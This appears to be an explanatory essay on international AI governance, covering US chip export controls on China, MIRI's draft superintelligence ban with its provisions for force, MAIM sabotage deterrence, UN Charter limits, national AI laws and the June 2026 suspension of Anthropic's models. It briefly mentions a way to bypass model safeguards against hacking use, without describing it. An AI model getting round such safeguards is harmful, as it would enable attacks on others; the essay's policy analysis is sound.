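In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the newest, to China. The terms, described in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, combined a condition on conduct with a cap on supply. Sellers had to show that the chips would not go to military users. They also had to show that the computing power exported would not exceed half of what went to customers in the United States, a cap that no Chinese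 company could raise by behaving more safely.

A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that it was meant to close a gap that had let Chinese companies rent, in other countries, American chips they weren't allowed to buy. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which would take over a month to perform 10²⁴ operations. Data centres that were already above it had 90 days to get a licence.

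The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports certain information. The official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), says the purpose is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

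The new rule applies based on where a company or its parent has its headquarters. It restricts careful and reckless Chinese developers alike, and China could not get it lifted by agreeing to limits on dangerous AI. For other countries, the rule depends more on what they do, but the condition is that they help contain China, not that they make AI safer. The United States may restrict imports from a country that tolerates evasion or limit its chip supply further.

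Controls of this kind may also weaken the trust that an assurance game depends on. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 18 November Xi called for closer cooperation on AI. The rule came into force the next day, when the two presidents were due to meet. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026) quotes China's commerce ministry promising countermeasures if the United States persisted. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that American safety proposals were another way to hold China back.

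Supporters of the controls can answer that a longer lead would give American developers time to be careful. A government that withholds chips can also offer to sell them to countries that join an agreement, which it couldn't do if it were already selling them freely. In July 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an earlier restriction on a weaker Nvidia chip as a negotiating chip in talks with China. Those talks were about trade and rare earths, but a government could make the same kind of offer in talks on AI safety.

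China would have to believe that the chips would keep coming if it complied. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in exchange for relief from sanctions, and the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. A promise of chips might be easier to believe if they were delivered in instalments, each after another successful inspection. Neither side would then have to give up much before seeing whether the other had kept its word.

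### Who is being coerced

Hathaway and Shapiro call outcasting a form of coercion, even though they present it as an alternative to violence. The word "coercion" fits an outsider better than a member, because the member consented to the penalty when it joined. An outsider that used to buy chips freely and now must accept a treaty to get them may have a fair complaint. But if the treaty protects everyone, the members have a fair complaint too, because the outsider enjoys that protection while refusing to share the burden.

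The November 2026 rule could penalize third countries as well as exporters. Malaysia has made no commitments to the United States under the rule, but it could face import restrictions unless it stops companies on its territory from evading the rule.

China's foreign ministry called the new U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). The restrictions leave China worse off, but they aren't coercion in the strict sense, because they aren't tied to any demand on its government. They would come closer to coercion if the United States offered to lift them in return for safety commitments, though China would probably still prefer that offer to restrictions it has no way to end.

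## Proposals backed by sanctions and military force

Trade penalties may come too late to stop a project that is nearly finished, so some proposals would let other states attack it. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed of these, a proposed ban on superintelligence, in November 2025.

### A ban led by the United States and China

Under the draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus and could later add members. A technical agency under the council would track chips and adjust the limits on training. In an emergency, its director could immediately change a limit for thirty days, but either government could veto the change.

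| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

Developers have already passed the main limit many times. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ by mid-2025. They set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The stricter limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from greatly improving models that people have already downloaded.

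Owners of more than 16 H100-class chips would have to move them to monitored sites within 120 days. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, running at full speed, would take two years to reach the main limit.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third of the previous year's amount. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years, which is under the limit. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose systems, methods for training across scattered sites and designs for more efficient AI chips. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Each government would punish its own citizens for forbidden research. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

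Members would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop superintelligence projects in countries outside the agreement. A member could therefore refuse to join an attack on an outsider but could not obstruct it. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up its larger groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking machines. After it left, other members could still attack it if it started a forbidden project.

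Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once. In one possible sequence, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, and start tracking chips at home. They then open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance. They adopt the limits and the provisions on force only after testing inspections together. The emergency channel that the two governments were discussing in late 2026 would belong to the second step.

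### When members could attack

Article XII of the draft lets any member act on "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to break the rules on training, chips or research. The member should normally try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but it can skip these steps in an emergency. It may then sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the hardware.

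The attack must be necessary and proportionate, and it must end once the threat is gone. The attacker may not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow a government. It must state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions, and the Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards.

The voting rules make this procedure weakest for China and the United States, where it matters most. The council can order a surprise inspection only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory and, presumably, a finding that it had broken the agreement. But an attack needs no vote. If the two governments disagreed about a suspicious data centre, they would have five days to exchange explanations, after which each would be free to act on its own judgement.

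An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It would create a council of fifteen, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a simple majority could order an inspection. Other states could outvote the United States or China, which would make the inspections more useful but probably make both countries less willing to sign.

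Arms control treaties usually don't mention the possible use of force. Scher and colleagues state it explicitly to deter governments that wrongly believe superintelligence would benefit them. A government that shared their fears would have its own reasons to hold back. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that frightened states might attack each other with or without an agreement, so inspections and a way to settle disputes could prevent a war. That is plausible, but a treaty that approves attacks in advance would also make it easier for a government to justify one.

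Scher and colleagues list many drawbacks of their plan. It would give up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt financial markets and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. A government could also abuse central control of chips and the monitoring of researchers to strengthen authoritarian rule, although Scher and colleagues consider this less dangerous than letting a few people control a superintelligence. They call their numerical limits guesses, and say their historical precedents show only that governments can take such measures, not that the measures work.

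In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not clearly capable enough to help much in building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That assumption is now out of date, because AI systems do a growing share of research at the leading companies. A ban that started today would probably need strict controls on running existing models too.

In the July 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues still write that the political will for the agreement does not exist, though there has been some movement since. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

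Other supporters of a ban propose milder enforcement. In June 2026, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called for an international ban in the magazine *Persuasion*. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) suggests that members respond to a project outside the agreement with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. The essay does not say what members should do if those measures fail, and it does not mention military force.

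### Sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of attack could restrain states even without a treaty. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Each state would disable the other's project before it was finished, and since each expects this, neither has much reason to start one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

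A state would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run. It could escalate to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder measures gives the rival a chance to back down.

This arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can wreck it, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out. Each must also believe that the other would really attack. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to build data centres away from cities, open them to inspection, and discuss in advance which actions would bring which response. Burying data centres to protect them would undermine the arrangement, because rivals might attack before the work was finished.

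Detecting the danger in time may be the hardest part. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less computing power than they expected. The opposite mistake is also possible. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, American spies might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. If each side knows that the other might make this mistake, both have a reason to strike first.

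In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, who co-wrote the proposed ban, argues that the plan is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers, which outsiders can see.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a usable line is the point at which AI systems take over AI research entirely. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They also think a vague line can deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But attacking a power grid is a single decision that a government can avoid, whereas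 companies are automating research gradually, so it is hard to say which step a rival should treat as crossing the line.

Sabotage may also do too little damage. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit, and that developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. In the war games he has seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become well protected against spies and hackers, only the threat of missiles will remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

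Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose a superintelligence is worth 100 to a government and the project costs 5. If rivals have a chance s of stopping the project, the government's expected gain is 100(1 − s) − 5, so it gives up only if s is above 95%. If the rivals also destroy other things worth 50 when they stop the project, that threshold falls to about 63%. But attacks on other targets would be much closer to an ordinary war.

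Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A government that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, and it might choose slower methods that alarm its rivals less. This argument is reasonable, but these effects fall far short of stopping the race.

They also argue that many of these dangers come from the race itself, since a frightened state could attack a rival even without a theory of deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats an attack as less certain. States have started wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could get far enough ahead to dominate the other when they are only months apart. Hendrycks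 and Khoja reply that automated research could quickly turn a small lead into a huge one.

Several writers would rather reduce the fear that might lead to an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use advanced AI to trample them. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes restraint on both sides. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI harder to disrupt so that rivals gain less by attacking it. This strategy is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which needs data centres to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that promises would help much, because rivals such as Russia would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

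### What bombing achieved in Iraq and Iran

Nobody has yet attacked a data centre to prevent superintelligence, so the best evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel's 1981 raid destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, but Iraq responded by starting a secret programme to enrich uranium. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that Iraq had been drifting, without a firm plan, towards the ability to make a bomb, and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to commit to a plan. The reactor was also poorly suited to making bomb material, and French technicians and international inspectors were watching it. The raid therefore probably delayed one route to a bomb but pushed Iraq onto another that outsiders couldn't see.

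Inspectors found and dismantled most of the secret programme after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998 for obstructing inspections, the inspectors left and did not return for almost four years. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing as a precedent for Article XII. It also shows the risk of such strikes, because the loss of inspectors left governments unsure what weapons programmes Iraq had, and in 2003 the United States invaded over programmes that no longer existed.

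Israel's strikes on Iran began on 13 June 2025, one day after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency declared Iran in breach of its obligations. The United States joined nine days later and bombed three sites, including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. American intelligence initially estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years.

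Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and in July it suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The strikes damaged the known plants but made it harder to learn what Iran still had. They also didn't end the dispute, and the United States and Israel began a larger bombing campaign at the end of February 2026.

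The use of force has had some success. In 2007 Israel destroyed a building in Syria that inspectors later judged was very probably a secret reactor. Syria did not retaliate or rebuild it. But Syria had depended on North Korean help, while Iraq and Iran had many scientists of their own who could start again. The United States and China could recover far more easily than any of these countries. An attack on one of their data centres would leave the researchers, the methods and probably copies of the models intact.

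### What the UN Charter permits

The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace, and a state can defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs".

Article XII relies on self-defence and says that this may require "pre-emptive actions". Many governments accept that a state may use force before it is attacked if the attack is clearly about to happen. Lawyers often trace the test to the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote in 1841 that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Training an AI model hardly meets this test, because the developer may intend no attack and the danger might be months away or never arrive.

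The Security Council called the Osirak raid a clear violation of the Charter. In 2025 the United States told the Council that it had bombed Iran in collective self-defence with Israel. Many international lawyers disagreed, but the Council, where the United States has a veto, did not condemn the strikes. Powerful states can evidently stretch the Charter's rule on self-defence without much penalty, but that doesn't make their actions legal.

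A treaty clause permitting attacks would have limited legal effect. It couldn't remove the UN Charter's protection from countries that haven't joined the treaty, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Members could agree to allow attacks on their own data centres, but lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent so far in advance, especially if it objects at the time of the attack. The safest legal route is a Security Council resolution. That could work against a small country, but the United States and China would veto any resolution aimed at themselves.

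The law is less clear about quieter methods. Spying alone doesn't count as force, but many governments say a cyberattack counts if it causes damage comparable to bombing. Wrecking thousands of chips might therefore qualify, while corrupting a training run might not. MAIM would also use threats to push rivals into agreements, and the Vienna Convention could make those agreements void.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change once governments understand the danger. They argue that trying to dominate the world with superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. The law might change too if most states came to agree, but they don't now.

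### Whether the danger justifies an attack

The moral argument for force is that almost any means of stopping a breach is justified if the breach could kill everyone. *Refining MAIM* cites MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The strength of this argument depends on how likely the attack is to help.

Suppose intelligence officers are 50% sure that a forbidden project exists. If completed, the project would have a 10% chance of killing everyone. Bombing it would have a 40% chance of stopping it for good. The attack would then lower the risk of extinction by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 2 percentage points. But if the target has nuclear weapons, the attack might start a nuclear war. A planner who considers such a war one tenth as bad as extinction should attack only if the chance of causing one is below 20%.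 If the officers are only 10% sure that the project exists, the limit falls to 4%.

Even these limits are too generous, since they leave out the people the attack would kill and the chance that it would drive the target to build in secret. Still, the calculation might justify an attack, even for someone who thinks the risk of extinction is fairly small, if there is good evidence that a project is close to completion and the country could not retaliate much.

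Anyone who accepts this reasoning has to accept it for both sides. Chinese officials could make the same calculation about a data centre in Texas, using their own estimates of the danger and their own intelligence reports, and few Americans would think the result gave China the right to bomb it.

Nobody knows how likely an attack on a nuclear power's AI project would be to start a nuclear war. India and Pakistan struck each other's air bases in May 2025 and stopped within days, and Ukraine destroyed Russian bombers a few weeks later without provoking a nuclear response. So an attack on a nuclear power need not lead to nuclear war. But a government might fight much harder for an AI project that it believed would decide its future, particularly if it feared that a further attack would target its nuclear forces.

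Covert sabotage can be blamed on the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who attacked, because a developer that expects sabotage from somebody is still deterred. But a victim will usually want to respond, and it may guess wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja also worry that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might resort to war if it couldn't disrupt or steal its rivals' models. If Russian hackers ruined an American training run, the United States might retaliate against China, and it might do the same after an ordinary hardware failure.

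The threat of force would also fall very unevenly. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel bombed them, whereas North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 and received sanctions. Article XII allows every member to attack a forbidden project, but few have the missiles or hackers to do it, and fewer would dare to attack the United States or China. The countries most exposed would be those with the least control over advanced AI. A small state that hosts a foreign company's data centre could be bombed for training that its own officials could not check.

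## How national law applies international rules to companies

A government that can stop a dangerous project on its own territory gives other countries less reason to attack it. To stop such a project, the government needs laws that bind companies, because an international agreement normally binds only states.

### From a treaty to a company

An international rule usually reaches a company in four steps. Governments agree on the rule, each passes a law requiring companies to follow it, a regulator checks whether they do, and those that don't face fines or prosecution. The Montreal Protocol obliged the United States to phase out CFCs, and Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to make American companies stop producing them. The Environmental Protection Agency could seek fines of up to $25,000 a day, and courts sent some CFC smugglers to prison.

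Some treaties explicitly require their members to enforce the rules domestically. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member to make it a crime for people on its territory to do what the treaty forbids governments to do.

Any of the four steps can fail. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken a treaty by not telling arrested Mexicans that they could contact their consulate, and that American courts had to review their cases. President George W. Bush told Texas to comply. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the international ruling did not bind American courts without a law from Congress, and Texas executed one of the prisoners that August. If a president signed an AI treaty, Congress would probably also have to pass a law before a court could fine a company for breaking the treaty.

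Regulators also need competent staff. A June 2026 executive order made three US agencies responsible for classified tests of new AI models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that one of them, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

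To make sure that each country applies shared rules, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that governments first agree on minimum standards and create an International AI Organization to maintain them. Each country would then write the standards into its own law.

In their example, a developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Before starting, it would have to describe its data, methods and hardware to the national regulator. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need licences and could not serve unlicensed developers.

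The new organization would audit countries rather than companies. It would certify a country that had passed the required laws and had a regulator able to enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips and models.

In a stricter version, a country could get its certificate only if its own law contained these trade restrictions. Punishing a violator normally takes political will, and each government would prefer to leave it to others. Here the restrictions would apply automatically, and a government that wanted to spare a violator would have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate.

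A small state without enough experts could ask the organization to inspect companies on its territory, but the state would still impose any penalty. Countries with leading developers would do their own inspections, so international officials would not have to see their companies' secrets.

That protects secrets but weakens the audit. If the American or Chinese government wanted to help a company cheat, the auditors would depend on information from the same regulator that was hiding the cheating. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, not systems built under a government's direct authority for military or intelligence work. A government could apparently keep its certificate while its defence ministry trained a model that no private company would be allowed to train.

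The import ban would be hard to apply too. Software crosses borders without going through customs, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge, and a buyer can't easily tell whether the maker of a car part used a forbidden model to design it. They think trade law would allow the restrictions because it has exceptions for safety and national security, provided that countries don't use the restrictions as disguised protectionism. A bigger worry is that if a large market leaves, others might follow, as they concede, and the strict version could then become the weaker one or disappear.

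### Aviation audits and Resolution 1540

The closest model for this plan is the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel. Its auditors check whether a country has proper aviation laws, licenses its crews and fixes safety problems. If the auditors doubt that a government can oversee its airlines or airports, they can issue a Significant Safety Concern.

The agency can't ground planes, but countries can enforce the international standards themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether foreign regulators meet the standards and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if its regulator doesn't. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet the same standards. Audits can also lead to help from other countries. After a 2016 audit in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there,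 and the country resolved the concern the audit had raised.

Trager and colleagues note that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, the year governments agreed to create the International Civil Aviation Organization, and 23 in 2019, when airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Better aircraft must explain a large part of the improvement. Governments also had little reason to cheat on safety rules, because unsafe planes kill their own citizens and bring no military advantage, whereas a country that is lax about AI safety might gain one.

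An audit of a regulator can also fail to reveal that it trusts its companies too much. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and other countries had relied on the American approval. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did. Certified countries would need the same freedom to block an AI model that its home regulator had approved.

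In 2004, the UN Security Council ordered all states in Resolution 1540, whatever treaties they had signed, to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, smugglers and other private actors. Investigators had just exposed a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which sold nuclear technology to Libya. A factory in Malaysia had made centrifuge parts for the network, and police there cleared the company.

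The resolution requires "appropriate effective" laws but doesn't define them. A Council committee reads governments' reports about themselves, but it doesn't inspect countries or punish those that do too little. More than 180 states have taken enough notice to send at least one report, though this doesn't show that their laws work. Malaysia passed a comprehensive law on exports of sensitive goods only in 2010.

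A Security Council resolution on AI modeled on Resolution 1540 would need no ratification, so it could bind countries much faster than a treaty. Resolution 1540 restricts private actors but not the weapons of the Council's permanent members, so the United States and China might accept a similar resolution on AI. For the same reason, it would not restrict their own government projects. Other countries could fairly object that the states with the most dangerous technology were writing laws for everyone else.

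### Laws an auditor could examine today

Several governments have passed binding AI laws, though nobody certifies these laws yet. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

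The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can also demand that a developer withdraw a model. The amendments it proposed in November 2025 mainly postponed rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and left the main duties and fines for general-purpose models in place.

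US states acted before Congress. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same month and will require large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028.

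China has regulated public AI services since 2023. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label content made by AI.

| Law | In force | Time to report a serious incident | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more |
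| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China's generative AI measures | August 2023 | Hours for major cybersecurity incidents, under separate rules | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year could owe the European Union $1.5 billion, while California's $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of its revenue. Suppose the developer could earn an extra $20 million by skipping a safety test and launching early. The European fine would deter it if the chance of paying the full amount was above 1.3%. A single Californian fine would not deter it even if the developer was certain to be caught, although it might still worry about lawsuits and its reputation.

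### Where these laws overlap

The European and American laws all require developers of the largest models to assess severe risks, explain how they manage those risks and report serious incidents. China also requires an assessment before a public launch, and its companies must report major cybersecurity incidents. These duties could form a shared minimum, and an auditor could check that every country requires developers to assess risks before release, keep records that a regulator can examine and report serious incidents promptly.

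The assessments overlap less than they appear to, because they have different purposes. Chinese officials have mostly used theirs to control what chatbots say, including about politics, whereas California's law covers disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A common rule would have to name the dangers that every assessment must cover.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a sample that excludes the United States and China. Almost all the jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical threshold to decide which models to cover. Most of the others rely on written descriptions, so two countries could agree on the duties and still disagree about which companies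 they apply to.

The laws also differ on models that a company uses only internally. California requires large developers to send the state government summaries of the risks from such use, while China's measures exempt systems that the public can't use. Shared minimum rules based on current law would therefore not cover a secret model that was automating its developer's research, nor would they limit how capable a model could become.

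The American part of this floor may not last. In December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to override or penalize state AI laws he considered burdensome, and the law firm DWT (2025) expected states to challenge any attempt to carry it out. In September 2026 senators were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026). A federal law would be a better basis for an international agreement, since foreign governments negotiate with Washington rather than California. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing the duties they impose, auditors would have fewer legal duties to certify compliance with.

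### How the United States stopped two models in June 2026

A US government order has already led a frontier developer to stop offering its best models, although no US law requires a licence to release AI. Anthropic, an American company, had just released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered it on 12 June 2026 to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone.

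Officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that kept users from using the models for hacking. On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and future releases. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after the company added more safeguards. Access returned the next day.

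The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the legal basis for the department's order was uncertain. One ground was a power to temporarily control new technologies essential to national security, but the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The other was the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered foreigners from every country. The department had also said in three earlier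 opinions that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes.

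The order also influenced OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which had not received one. On 26 June the company limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and it launched the model widely only after officials approved in July. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now knew there were "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate, according to S&P Global (2026).

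This was much faster than any treaty procedure, but it worked because the models ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. A similar letter could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. The letter also restricted only who could use the models, so Anthropic's American staff could presumably have kept training a more powerful one. A government that had promised to limit training would need a different legal power.

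### The rule-of-law objection

Critics object mainly to how the government blocked the model, and less to its ability to do so. They argue that companies should be able to learn the rules in advance, that the same rules should apply to their competitors, and that a court should be able to review the decision. Trump's executive order, issued ten days before the letter, created a voluntary testing scheme and expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and didn't need to.

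The department did not publish its reasons, so nobody outside the government could judge whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out that a grudge against Anthropic influenced the export order. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop limits on the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Fortune, 2026). That was a separate case, and the administration's allies deny that the dispute influenced the export order. But the Center for American Progress's *The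 Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president with this power could delay one company's model while approving a rival's, or give early access to political friends. The government finished its voluntary framework in August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that by mid-October the government had neither published the framework nor revealed which models it covered.

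Both the Center for American Progress and Anthropic would leave the power to block models in place. The think tank proposes temporary restrictions, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn them. Anthropic wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Kessler answered calls for clearer rules by saying that more regulation doesn't necessarily bring more security. An emergency may leave no time for a hearing, but a law could let an order take effect at once and expire unless a court confirmed it within a few weeks.

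Other countries have an interest in this too, because their citizens lost access to both models overnight and their governments had no say. If the United States promised to apply an international standard, an auditor could confirm from the June episode that the government was able to stop a developer. But because the framework is secret, the auditor could not tell whether the government would apply the same standard to every company.

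## Arguments against coercive methods

Many people who want governments to coordinate on AI oppose using force or threats to achieve it. Some object on principle, while others expect coercion to fail or to create new dangers. They don't all mean the same thing by "coercion", and philosophers also disagree about its definition.

### Threats, offers and power

Coercion can be physical or volitional, as Kiener explains in *Coercion*. Destroying a data centre is physical coercion. Threatening to destroy it unless the owner shuts it down is volitional coercion, because the owner still chooses to act. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree. Most philosophers think offers don't coerce.

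It isn't always clear what "worse off" should be compared with. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article began the modern debate, imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning but promises to skip a day if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat the slave. Nozick thought the right comparison was with the treatment the slave would prefer, so the slave is being coerced.

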